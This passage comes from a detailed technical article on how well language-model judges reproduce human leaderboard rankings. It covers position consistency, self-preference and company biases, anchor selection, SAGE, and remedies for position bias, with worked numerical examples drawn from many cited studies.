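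In Arena's head-to-head comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the higher-rated of two models over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. All its errors above 10 points were therefore on gaps of 10 to 15 points, so its accuracy in that range is lower than the overall figure. At a 15-point gap, people prefer the higher-rated model only 52% of the time. Below 5 points, even live votes can't separate the models.

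AutoEval has advantages over the judges in the study by Gao and colleagues. It learned from millions of votes by the same public whose ranking it predicts, and it scores responses to prompts from the live site. According to Arena, it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These results are weak evidence of how well it would predict the preferences of a different group, such as doctors or lawyers.

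### Accurate verdicts and accurate rankings

Gao and colleagues tested whether the judge that agrees with people on the most individual verdicts is also the best choice for a leaderboard. They used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences between responses from 22 systems. They first ranked the judges by how many of their verdicts matched the human ones. Then they used each judge's verdicts to rank the systems, and ranked the judges again by how closely their system rankings matched the one built from human verdicts.

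Ordering the judges by verdict accuracy gave a substantially different result from ordering them by how well they ranked systems, although both orders were based on the same prompts, responses and human preferences. The order based on system rankings was very similar to the one from the main experiment, which used other systems and prompts. A judge's skill at ranking systems on one dataset therefore seems to predict its skill on another better than its verdict accuracy does.

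The type of response used to test a judge matters too. The researchers also used LLMBar, a dataset with a natural part, which contains responses from real systems, and an adversarial part, which contains responses that other researchers wrote to mislead judges. Judges' accuracy on the natural part better predicted how well they ranked systems. Resistance to deliberately misleading responses is still worth measuring, but ordinary systems may seldom produce responses like these.

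A similar split appears in search. In the LLMJudge challenge, teams used language models to label how relevant each passage was to a query. Tau between the resulting system rankings and the human ranking varied little across submissions, while Cohen's kappa with the human labels varied more.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three search systems each return 100 passages, and people label 80, 60 and 40 of them relevant. A stricter labeller rejects a quarter of the passages that people accepted, which leaves 60, 45 and 30. It disagrees with people on 45 of 300 labels, so kappa is 0.71, but the systems stay in the same order, so tau is 1. Many labellers of varying strictness would get the same tau, so tau couldn't identify the best of them.

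Tau isn't always the steadier measure, though. Across the five judges that Han and Kim tested, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

*JuStRank*, by Gera and colleagues, examines the errors that damage rankings. It compares the system rankings produced by 48 judge configurations, which combine different models with different ways of asking for a verdict. It focuses on decisiveness and bias. A decisive judge tends to exaggerate the difference between two systems when people only slightly prefer one. A biased judge tends to rate a particular system higher or lower than people do.

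Decisiveness by itself doesn't change the order of the systems. If people prefer X to Y 56% of the time and a decisive judge prefers X 65% of the time, both rank X first. The wider margin helps because chance would almost never reverse a 65% preference over 500 prompts. A model can be more decisive than the public because human votes mix many tastes, while a single model may apply much the same taste to every prompt.

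A judge's bias can change the order of systems, as in the first section's example, where the judge reversed the top two. Adding prompts doesn't correct this, because it only makes the wrong order more certain.

A judge may favour a system that is the same model as itself. As mentioned in the first section, Arena found that language-model judges prefer their own responses much more often than people do. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may really write better responses. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, criticise existing measurements for failing to separate a judge's bias from the quality of its own responses.

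*Play Favorites* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own responses with those it gives other models' responses, adjusting for how good human experts thought each response was. Across more than 5,000 responses, some of the nine judges, including GPT-4o, still favoured their own work. Some also favoured responses from models in the same family.

Tau changes little when a judge favors its own model. If a judge ranks 18 systems perfectly except that it moves its own model from fifth place to first, only four pairs are in the wrong order and tau is still 0.95, even though the wrong system now leads the ranking. A researcher can find the error by checking the judge's own model and its relatives separately, or by leaving them out.

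Using several judges helps only if their biases differ. Ding (2026) warns in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models can agree because they share a bias, a memorised shortcut or a preference for an option's position. A unanimous panel may therefore agree with humans no better than one of its members does.

### The choice of opponent

Many leaderboards save money by comparing every system with the same opponent, called an anchor or baseline. If X beats the anchor and the anchor beats Y, the leaderboard ranks X above Y without comparing them directly, which assumes that X would also beat Y.

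Judges' verdicts don't always fit this assumption. Suppose a judge prefers X to Z on 55% of prompts, Z to Y on 55%, and Y to X on 75%. If Z is the anchor and the other systems are compared only with it, the ranking is X, Z, Y. If every system is compared with every other, Y wins 60% of its comparisons, Z 50% and X 40%, which reverses the ranking.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu et al., 2025) found such cycles in judges' verdicts. Replacing the fixed opponent with a round robin, in which every system meets every other, raised tau with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863, so the share of pairs in the human order rose from 91% to 93%. This gain is modest for a method that needs a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of systems.

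The loss can be much larger with a badly chosen anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of a newer version of Arena Hard. They also had five judges compare every pair of models on every prompt, which took more than 866,000 verdicts. They could then measure how well the ranking from each anchor matched the judge's ranking from all pairs and the human ranking from Arena.

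The table gives tau for some of the anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Anchor | Tau with the judge's full ranking | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the set and the worst anchor on both measures. Models near the bottom, such as Llama 4 Maverick, were also poor anchors for reproducing the judge's full ranking, and those in the middle did best. Gao and colleagues had already found that, for most strong judges, a better reference system gave a worse match with Arena. This is a problem for leaderboards, which often choose a very strong or very weak model as the anchor because it makes an easily understood standard.

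An extreme anchor gives too many identical results. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts could not separate the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the models get different verdicts against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, an average of 45% of prompts were informative about a given pair, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the highest of any anchor. Anchors with more informative prompts generally produced rankings closer to the judge's full ranking.

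These losses increase the number of prompts a leaderboard needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where the verdicts differ, detecting this with 80% probability in a one-sided test at the 5% level takes 617 informative prompts. That means about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

The table's two columns also show that a good anchor can't correct for differences between the judge's preferences and people's. The ranking with Gemma 3 27B as the anchor differs from the judge's full ranking on only five of 231 pairs. Those five pairs can change tau with the human ranking by only about 0.05, so tau between the full ranking and the human one must be between about 0.46 and 0.57. Even a ranking based on this judge's comparisons of every pair of models would order roughly a quarter of the pairs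 differently from Arena's voters.

This is much worse than the values above 0.8 that Gao and colleagues report for strong judges. Many of the 22 models are recent and strong, so people may give them similar ratings, and the prompts and judge also differ. The comparison is still a reason not to quote the older figures as if they applied to current systems.

As an anchor, Qwen 3 235B is one of the worst at reproducing the judge's full ranking but the second best at matching human rankings. Some of its errors relative to the judge must therefore have moved the ranking closer to human opinion, perhaps by luck. A developer without human data can find an anchor that approximates the judge's full ranking with fewer comparisons, but can't tell whether people would rank the models the same way.

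Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of anchor affects results about as much as the choice of judge. They recommend using a middling model as the anchor for leaderboards that need one, and comparing systems directly when there are only two or three to rank.

### Errors in the human ranking

The human ranking, treated so far as the correct answer, is also an estimate. Arena shows models as tied when its confidence intervals don't separate them. A researcher who sorts the models strictly by score treats some tied models as definitely better than others.

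Noise in the human votes limits the tau that even a perfect judge would get on average. Suppose that a ranking of 18 systems contains ten pairs that are too close to separate with the available votes, so that chance decides their order. A perfect judge would disagree with the human ranking on about five of those pairs, for an average tau of 0.93. A judge that scored 0.87 would then be only 0.06 below a perfect judge's average. Where the individual votes are available, a researcher can estimate this limit by splitting the votes at random into two halves and comparing the rankings they produce, although each half will be noisier than the full set.

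Votes on individual responses are also uncertain because, as Arena notes, users value different qualities and a tie can mean two good responses or two bad ones. More votes make the average preference more precise, but people with different needs may still disagree with it.

Researchers also can't always repeat the human test. Gao and colleagues could see which systems were compared and which won, but not the prompts and responses, because Chatbot Arena hadn't fully released them. Their judges read different responses from those the voters saw, so some of the disagreement may come from the change of prompts, as with *JuStRank*.

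Critics argue that the site's procedures also distort the ranking. A study by Singh and colleagues, reported by The Decoder, found that 205 of 243 models had been removed from the platform without explanation, and that open models were disproportionately affected. Many pairs of models seldom or never meet, so the ranking compares them through shared opponents. Removing an important shared opponent makes that comparison less reliable.

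Arena rejected the study's conclusions, saying that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that it still samples models from a wide range of providers. This addresses the charge of favouritism more directly than the statistical problem. Showing the best models more often makes their ranks more certain but leaves less data on the others. Since tau gives every pair equal weight, errors in the human ranking of rarely shown models can lower a judge's score as much as the judge's own mistakes about the best ones.

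## Does a judge that is consistent under swapping rank as people do?

A high score on either measure does not imply a high score on the other. Suppose people rank four systems in the order W, X, Y, Z, and the systems' responses get longer from W to Z. A judge that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict in both display orders, so its position consistency is 100%. But it ranks the systems Z, Y, X, W, so its tau with the human ranking is −1.

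A judge can also change its verdict on half the pairs when the order is swapped and still rank the systems as people do. Suppose people rank four systems W, X, Y and Z from best to worst. The judge always picks the first slot when it compares neighbours (W with X, X with Y, Y with Z) but picks the better system on the other three pairs, so its position consistency is 50%. If each changed verdict counts as a tie, W gets half a win against X and full wins against Y and Z, for a total of 2.5. X, Y and Z get 2, 1 and 0.5, so the judge's order matches the human one and tau is 1.

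The table compares these judges with two others.

| Judge | Position consistency | Wins for W, X, Y, Z | Plain tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1 |
| Flips on neighbours, right on the rest | 50% | 2.5, 2, 1, 0.5 | 1 |
| Right on neighbours, flips on the rest | 50% | 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.83 |
| Wrong on neighbours in both orders, right on the rest | 100% | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

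Two judges are consistent on 50% of pairs, but only the one that changes its verdict under swapping for systems next to each other in the human ranking reproduces that ranking in full. It also agrees with the human ranking better than the judge that prefers the worse of two neighbouring systems in both presentation orders, because a changed verdict still gives the better system half a win, while a consistent mistake gives it none.

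Over many prompts, flips mostly reduce the number of verdicts that affect the ranking. Suppose a judge compares two systems on 500 prompts, flips on 400 of them, and picks the better system on each of the other 100 with probability 60%. The flips add 200 wins to each side, so the 100 consistent verdicts decide the order, and they put the better system first about 97% of the time. The judge's position consistency is only 20%, but it ranks the two systems about as reliably as a judge that never flips and is given 100 prompts.

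Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove a general version of this independence. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves quality unchanged and change it when an edit alters quality. They show that a judge can have any combination of success rates on these two requirements, so even perfect stability does not show whether a judge notices changes in quality. Their example is a thermometer stuck at one reading. Similarly, a judge that calls every pair a tie is perfectly consistent in a swap test but does not rank anything.

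They also found a large gap in practice when seven judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When set to be about equally stable, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of edits that should not have mattered, such as changes of tone, but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that should have mattered. The edits altered a single text rather than the order of two responses, so the figures don't measure position consistency.

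Stability across repeated runs is no better as a substitute for agreement with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges each scored 300 responses three times. Both were highly repeatable, but their scores correlated only weakly with the ratings of nine people (0.34 and 0.28). Norman and colleagues also found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were stable while favouring one slot.

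### Flips on close and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker argue that an overall consistency rate is misleading because it counts every flip equally. They use the Bradley–Terry model and write Δ for the difference between two items' log-strengths. The stronger item should win 52.5% of comparisons when Δ is 0.1 and 95.3% when Δ is 3.

The log-probabilities of the two possible results differ by exactly Δ. For a close pair, the two results are almost equally likely, so a flip lowers the log-likelihood only slightly. For the pair with a Δ of 3, the odds against the weaker item winning are 20 to 1, so a flip is strong evidence that the judge has made an error.

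Counting a flip as a tie gives the stronger item a 50% share, which is nearly right for the close pair but 45 points too low for the distant one. Brocai and Becker add that errors on distant pairs tend to push an item's score in the same direction, while noise on close pairs averages out. Errors on distant pairs also shrink the differences between scores, which makes the ranking less accurate for the same number of comparisons.

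Shi and colleagues found that flips are more common when the quality gap is small. If so, most of the flips counted in an overall rate do little harm to a ranking, and the few that do serious harm barely change the rate.

The argument is about likelihood, whereas Kendall's tau counts every discordant pair equally. But a ranking can't reverse a distant pair without also reversing others. Suppose A is k places above B in the human ranking and the judge puts B above A. The judge must then misplace each of the k − 1 items between them relative to A, B or both, so at least k pairs are discordant. With nine systems, putting the worst above the best lowers tau to 0.56 or less, while reversing only two neighbours lowers it to 0.94.

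The argument also depends on showing each pair in both orders or in a random order. If one system always comes first, a judge's bias toward the first slot helps that system in every close comparison, and adding more prompts will not average out the bias.

Brocai and Becker tested the idea in a simulation. They drew item strengths from a normal distribution and used the Bradley–Terry model to generate human verdicts. Every simulated judge agreed with exactly 60% of those verdicts, but some spread their disagreements evenly across pairs, while others disagreed mostly on pairs of items far apart in strength. The more a judge's disagreements fell on these distant pairs, the worse its ranking was.

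The effect was stronger when the simulated people always chose the stronger item. It was weaker when judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing. It also shrank as agreement rose above 60%, because every judge then came close to a perfect ranking. Where a judge makes errors therefore matters most when it makes many of them.

### Tests on school texts

To test whether real judges behave this way, Brocai and Becker took 200 texts with known quality gaps from each of two educational collections. In CLEAR, teachers had compared reading passages in pairs and chosen the one that students would find easier. In ASAP 2.0, human raters had scored student essays from 1 to 6. Six small judges compared pairs of texts in both orders.

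In the table, "distant" means the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in human ratings. Ranking accuracy is Spearman's rho between the judge's ranking and the human one, not Kendall's tau.

| Judge | CLEAR: consistency, all pairs | CLEAR: distant pairs | CLEAR: rho | ASAP: consistency, all pairs | ASAP: distant pairs | ASAP: rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
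| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The most striking case is Gemma 3 4B, which flipped on 78% of pairs on CLEAR, always choosing whichever text came first, while GPT-5.4 nano flipped on 22%. Yet their rankings were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 9% of the closest pairs, but its choices on the distant pairs were enough to place the texts roughly where people did. Among the other five judges, Gemma 3 12B had the lowest consistency on CLEAR and the most accurate ranking.

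Each combination of judge and collection gives one data point, for 12 in all. Across these points, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, and 0.25 with consistency on the closest quarter. Its correlation with the share of flips that favored the first slot was 0.13, so the direction of a judge's bias had almost no relation to its ranking accuracy.

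Only the result for distant pairs was statistically significant after a correction for testing five measures. With 12 points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from about zero to 0.86, so overall consistency could be unrelated to ranking accuracy or strongly related to it. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their test could easily miss a moderate effect, but argue that a measure this noisy is of little use for choosing a judge.

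Much of the 0.56 correlation comes from one model, Gemma 3 4B. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of roughly 0.25 for overall consistency and 0.85 for consistency on distant pairs. Overall consistency therefore separated a very inconsistent judge from the rest but did little to order the others.

Consistency on distant pairs predicts ranking accuracy much better, but it loses the main advantage of a swap test, which is that it needs no human ratings. The distant pairs have to be identified first, and Brocai and Becker used human ratings to do that. Anyone with human ratings of the same texts can compare the judge's ranking with the human ranking directly.

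The results may not carry over to leaderboards either, because school texts vary widely in quality and the judges were small models. Brocai and Becker used these texts because they could find no suitable collection of chatbot responses with human ratings for each item. They expect close pairs to matter more when people rank strong, similar models.

Flips also had little effect on an overall result in *Ideation Arena* (2026), where 11 judges compared 500 pairs of research proposals in both orders. Ten judges were consistent on between 70.6% and 92.5% of pairs, and GPT-4o on 45.0%. Yet the ranking of the judges by accuracy was nearly the same in both display orders, with a rho of 0.94. This ranks judges rather than proposals or their authors, so it supports Brocai and Becker only indirectly.

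### Five judges on the same Arena battles

Han and Kim used chatbot responses to test whether judges that are consistent under swapping rank systems as people do. They took 4,000 battles between nine systems from a public Chatbot Arena dataset collected between April and July 2025. They excluded ties and "both are bad" votes, so each battle had one human vote for one of the two responses. Five judges read every battle in both orders and could call a tie. If both verdicts named the same system, that system won. Otherwise, the battle counted as a tie.

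The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the human votes and to each judge's results, then compared the rankings.

| Judge | Position consistency | Cohen's kappa with human votes | Tau-b with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.202 | 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 0.302 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 0.266 | 0.889 |
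| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 0.052 | 0.167 |

The two most consistent judges, Opus and Sonnet, put 30 of the 36 pairs of systems in the human order. Flash-Lite and Haiku flipped more often but put 34 pairs in that order. Luna was the least consistent judge and had by far the worst ranking, with 21 pairs in the human order.

The least consistent judge, Luna, was therefore also the worst at ranking, but the most consistent judges were not the best. The five judges form ten pairs. In the four pairs that include Luna, the more consistent judge had the higher tau. In four others it had the lower tau, and in the remaining two the taus were equal, so Kendall's tau between the judges' consistency and their ranking accuracy is zero. With only five judges, this is weak evidence about judges in general, but it does show that choosing the most consistent one can be a mistake.

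Repeat stability matched ranking accuracy better. On battles that the judges read three times in each order, Flash-Lite reached the same result every time, followed by Haiku (94%), Opus (87%), Sonnet (85%) and Luna (81%). But Han and Kim ran only Flash-Lite and Haiku at temperature zero, which may explain the pattern.

Kappa was low for every judge, partly because the sample contains no human ties, so each of a judge's ties counts as a disagreement. Ties can't explain why Haiku did better than Opus, though, because Haiku had more of them (17.5% against 11.6%).

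### Biases that survive a swap

Han and Kim checked whether randomly scattered errors alone could explain the rankings. For each judge, they kept the share of ties and the rate of agreement on other verdicts, but placed the disagreements at random among the battles. Repeating this gave the range of taus expected from a judge that makes as many errors but favors no system. Every judge's actual tau, even Luna's, fell within the middle 95% of its range.

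This result does not show that the errors were random. With only nine systems to rank, random errors can produce a wide range of taus, so tau alone can't distinguish them from biased errors.

Han and Kim did find biases when they compared the judges' scores for each company's systems with the voters' scores, counting each win as 1 and each tie as 0.5. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than voters did. Those systems held the last three places in the human ranking, so this bias helps explain Luna's low tau. Opus and Sonnet also scored them higher, by 0.101 and 0.072, and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

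Flash-Lite and Haiku were also biased, but their biases did less harm. Both favoured Google's and OpenAI's systems, which held the first four places in the human ranking, and marked down the rest. The biases therefore mostly exaggerated differences that voters already saw, which is an example of the decisiveness that Gera and colleagues describe.

A swap test can't detect any of these preferences, because a judge can favor a system's responses in either position. Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove them either. For each of 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Han and Kim looked for the smallest number of verdicts that would reproduce that preference at least 95% of the time. For Flash-Lite and Haiku, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the pairs. Opus didn't reach 95% on eight pairs and Luna didn't on 16, even with the largest samples available, which had up to 100 verdicts.

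The researchers also tried repeating a comparison with a judge from a different company, another check that needs no human labels. This helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna alone reached a clear conclusion on 14 of 23 pairs of systems and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and no conclusion on the other 15 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were both wrong about the same one, so repeating the test gained nothing. Without human votes, a user could not tell whether the second judge was filtering out mistakes or adding nothing.

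The human votes have limits too. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the battles where none of them called a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. A bias shared by the judges could explain this, but so could voters with unusual tastes, since each battle had only one vote. The human ranking is also uncertain, because the votes showed a statistically clear preference for only 23 of the 33 pairs of systems that met in battles.

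Voters' preferences aren't always a measure of quality either. Han and Kim suggest that Opus and Sonnet may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. They also ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may have made it a worse judge. They dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some results, for what they describe as practical reasons.

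### Similar systems and single verdicts

The case for caring about consistency is stronger when the systems are similar. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) compared popular automatic leaderboards with Chatbot Arena. A version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length had a tau of 0.87 over all pairs of systems. For systems with scores less than two points apart, tau was only 0.20, which means the leaderboard ordered only about 60% of those pairs as people did, compared with 50% by chance. Recent papers that use AlpacaEval to show that a new training method works report improvements of about two points.

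Arena Hard's tau fell similarly, from 0.77 to 0.21. These figures differ from those of Gao and colleagues because Xu and colleagues grouped systems by the leaderboard's own scores rather than by human ratings. Grouping by leaderboard score shows how far a developer can trust a small gain before any people have voted.

If a judge changes its verdicts on close pairs when their order is swapped, it has no easy comparisons to rely on when all the pairs are close. Fewer changes would give it more usable verdicts, but those verdicts would improve the ranking only if they matched people's preferences. Brocai and Becker similarly say that reducing position bias helps a judge that already agrees well with people make finer distinctions.

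Consistency also matters when people use verdicts one at a time, as in training and best-of-n selection, because the errors may never get a chance to cancel out. On a flipped pair, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so without ties

accuracy averaged over both orders ≤ (1 + position consistency) / 2

A judge with 60% position consistency can therefore be right in at most 80% of its verdicts. Position consistency does not limit tau in this way as long as some verdicts are consistent, as the example of the judge that flips on neighbours shows.

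Some of the best evidence that consistency is a guide to agreement with people comes from changing a judge's prompt while keeping the model the same. In *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B many rewordings of the same instructions. The model agreed with people most when the wording led it to choose each answer position about half the time, and agreed less as its choices became more lopsided.

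This is partly because a judge that picks the first slot 80% of the time can be right on at most 70% of pairs if the better response comes first in half of them. Zhou and colleagues then searched, without human labels, for the prompt wording that made the judge's choices most balanced between slots. This raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B. But a judge can pick each slot equally often and still be inconsistent under swapping, because favoring the first slot in some pairs can offset favoring the second in others.

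Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured position consistency directly. They reworded each prompt ten times and found that judges generally agreed more with people under the wordings where they were more consistent. The link was stronger for Llama 3 8B than for Gemma 2 9B, which they suggest is less sensitive to wording.

Across the ten models, their figures give a rank correlation (rho) between consistency and agreement with human labels of 0.93 for comparing summaries, but only 0.47 for putting events in order. Phi-3-mini shows why the second correlation is lower. It was consistent on 85.5% of the event pairs, more than most of the models, but agreed with the labels on only 60.2%, the lowest of the ten.

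Liu and colleagues also found that consistency can improve while agreement does not. Training Llama 3 8B on human preferences between summaries raised its consistency from 70.2% to 88.4% and its agreement with people from 64.3% to 70.3%. When they used a larger training set with the contradictions removed, consistency rose to 91.2%, but agreement stayed about the same, at 70.1%.

### SAGE, a test without human labels

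If consistency were a reliable guide to accuracy, researchers could evaluate judges without paying people to label responses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* proposes SAGE, a test that works without such labels and has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, which takes 19,500 verdicts. A full run costs less than $7, while the paper estimates that the same work would cost about $82,000 with human experts.

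SAGE has an easy version, in which six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and a hard one, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers. The easy version resembles a leaderboard. The hard version is closer to training or best-of-n selection, where a judge chooses between answers from the same model.

The main measure is the flip rate, with half flips included. The table shows five of the 13 judges.

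| Judge | Flip rate, easy version | Flip rate, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Swapping changed every judge's verdicts much more often on the hard version. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, changed its verdict on a quarter of the pairs. A judge that looks dependable when it compares different models may therefore be a poor source of rewards for training a single model.

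SAGE's second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all the judge's preferences on a question to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. It is meant to count cycles as well as flips, but each flipped pair needs at least one change, so the measure can't be lower than 15 times the flip rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy version, that minimum is 1.08 and the reported value is 1.09. On the hard version, the figures are 3.75 and 4.08. Most of the second measure therefore comes from flips. Brocai and Becker found a similar overlap, with a correlation of 0.93 between inconsistency and violations of transitivity.

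The paper argues that the second measure gives a lower bound on a judge's errors. If the correct preferences form a ranking, a judge whose verdicts don't fit any ranking must have made at least as many errors as the minimum number of verdicts that would have to change to make them fit one. The reasoning is sound, but the bound can be far too low. The verdicts of a judge that always picks the longer answer already fit a ranking by length, so the bound is zero even if every verdict is wrong.

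In practice, though, judges that flipped more also made more errors. Across the 13 judges, the flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2 questions that have known answers.

These correlations are much higher than Brocai and Becker's 0.56, but SAGE's comparison uses errors on single verdicts, and half the verdicts on fully flipped pairs are errors by definition. Brocai and Becker compared consistency with the accuracy of a whole ranking, in which many of those errors cancel. The paper also reports that judges with lower flip rates gave narrower confidence intervals on Arena Hard, with a correlation of 0.64. But narrow intervals show only that a ranking is precise, and a judge with a steady bias can give a precise ranking that is wrong.

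Twenty graduate students also compared answers to 50 questions from each version of SAGE, with different students judging the two orders so that nobody could rely on memory. The verdicts differed between the orders on 14.5% of pairs in the easy version and 33.2% in the hard one. Both figures are higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and the SAGE paper concludes that human annotation is an unreliable standard. But the students' figures include ordinary disagreements between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

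How closely consistency tracks accuracy also depends on which judges are compared. SAGE's 13 judges range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a more capable model is likely to flip less and make fewer mistakes, even if neither causes the other. The five judges that Han and Kim tested were much closer in consistency, and the most consistent of them were not the most accurate. A cheap test like SAGE can help rule out judges whose single verdicts are too unstable to use, but choosing between the rest still requires some human votes on the kind of responses they will judge.

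## What do averaging both orders, correction and training achieve?

Some remedies for position bias leave the judge as it is and change how researchers collect or combine its verdicts. Others retrain the judge.

### Random order, both orders and discarded flips

The remedy that needs the fewest verdicts is to show each pair of responses once, in random order. Over many prompts, each system then gets the favoured slot in about half its comparisons with each opponent. The balance has to hold for each pair of systems. For example, if the judge favours the first slot and system X always comes first against Y and second against Z, X fills both slots equally often but still gets undeserved wins over Y and undeserved losses to Z.

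Another remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict flips, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2023. This doubles the number of verdicts. Each response appears in the favoured slot once, so a flip gives each system half a win.

Suppose a judge with no random noise compares systems X and Y on 500 prompts. It picks X in both orders on 24% of them, Y in both orders on 16%, and whichever response comes first on the other 60%.

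| Procedure | Verdicts | X's expected score | Chance that X ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 500 | 84% | Almost 100% |
| Y always first | 500 | 24% | Almost 0% |
| Random order | 500 | 54% | 96% |
| Both orders, flips count as ties | 1,000 | 54% | 99.8% |
| Both orders, flips discarded | 1,000 | 60% | 99.8% |
| Random order, 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 54% | 99.4% |

With a fixed order, whichever system is in the first slot wins. Randomising the order or judging both orders splits the benefit of that slot evenly, so the consistent verdicts decide the ranking. But the judge's position consistency is 40% in every row, because the judge still changes its verdict on 60% of pairs when the responses swap places. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) calls the tie rule a compromise because it requires two judgements per pair without making the judge more reliable. The inconsistency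 matters little for a ranking with enough prompts, but a developer who needs a verdict on each pair gets a tie on most of them.

Judging both orders isn't always the best use of a fixed number of verdicts either. Counting a flip as half a win removes the random effect of order, which lowers the variance per prompt by a quarter of the flip rate. Using each second verdict on a new prompt instead halves the variance of the average. If X's expected score is p, judging both orders is better only when the flip rate is above 2p(1 − p), or about 50% for closely matched systems. The judge in the example is above that threshold. The average judge that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench flipped on only 9.9% of pairs, so new prompts in random order would be a much better use of the verdicts. New prompts require new responses from every system, though, and a researcher still needs some swapped pairs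 to measure the flip rate.

Discarding flips also takes two verdicts per pair. With only two systems, it always gives the same winner as counting flips as ties, because the half-wins cancel. With more systems, the two methods can rank them differently. Suppose X gets 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 flips against a fixed opponent, while Y gets 12 wins, 3 losses and 85 flips. Counting flips as ties puts X ahead, with 60% against 54.5%. Discarding them puts Y ahead, with 80% against 67%, although Y's figure is based on only 15 pairs.

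Discarding pairs where the judge's verdict flips with the order can also overstate its agreement with humans, because the remaining pairs tend to be the easy ones. The 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is an example.

Averaging the strength of the judge's preference across the two orders is more precise. In the earlier example of a close pair, X had a 77% chance of winning when it came first and 31% when it came second. If only the likelier verdict in each order is counted, the verdict flips and the pair is scored as a tie. The average is 54%, which keeps the slight preference for X. This method also takes two runs, and it only works with a judge that gives probabilities or graded preferences.

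Randomising the order can also help when a judge ranks a whole list. Zhou, Solmaz and colleagues (2025), in *TextMineX*, had judges rank five models by how well they extracted facts from reports on landmine clearance. The reference ranking was based on annotated facts, not human preferences. GPT-4o's tau was 0.4 with a basic prompt, 0.8 with a prompt requiring explicit reasoning against set criteria, and 1.0 when the order was also random. With five models, the new instructions therefore corrected two pairs and randomising corrected one more.

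Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 0.4 throughout, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to persistent position bias. But a random order should spread the benefit of a favoured position across all five models, so Llama's remaining errors probably had another cause.

### Why averaging makes a judge look less discerning

Averaging both orders has a less obvious side effect, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out and test. Their model gives the chance that the response in the first slot wins as

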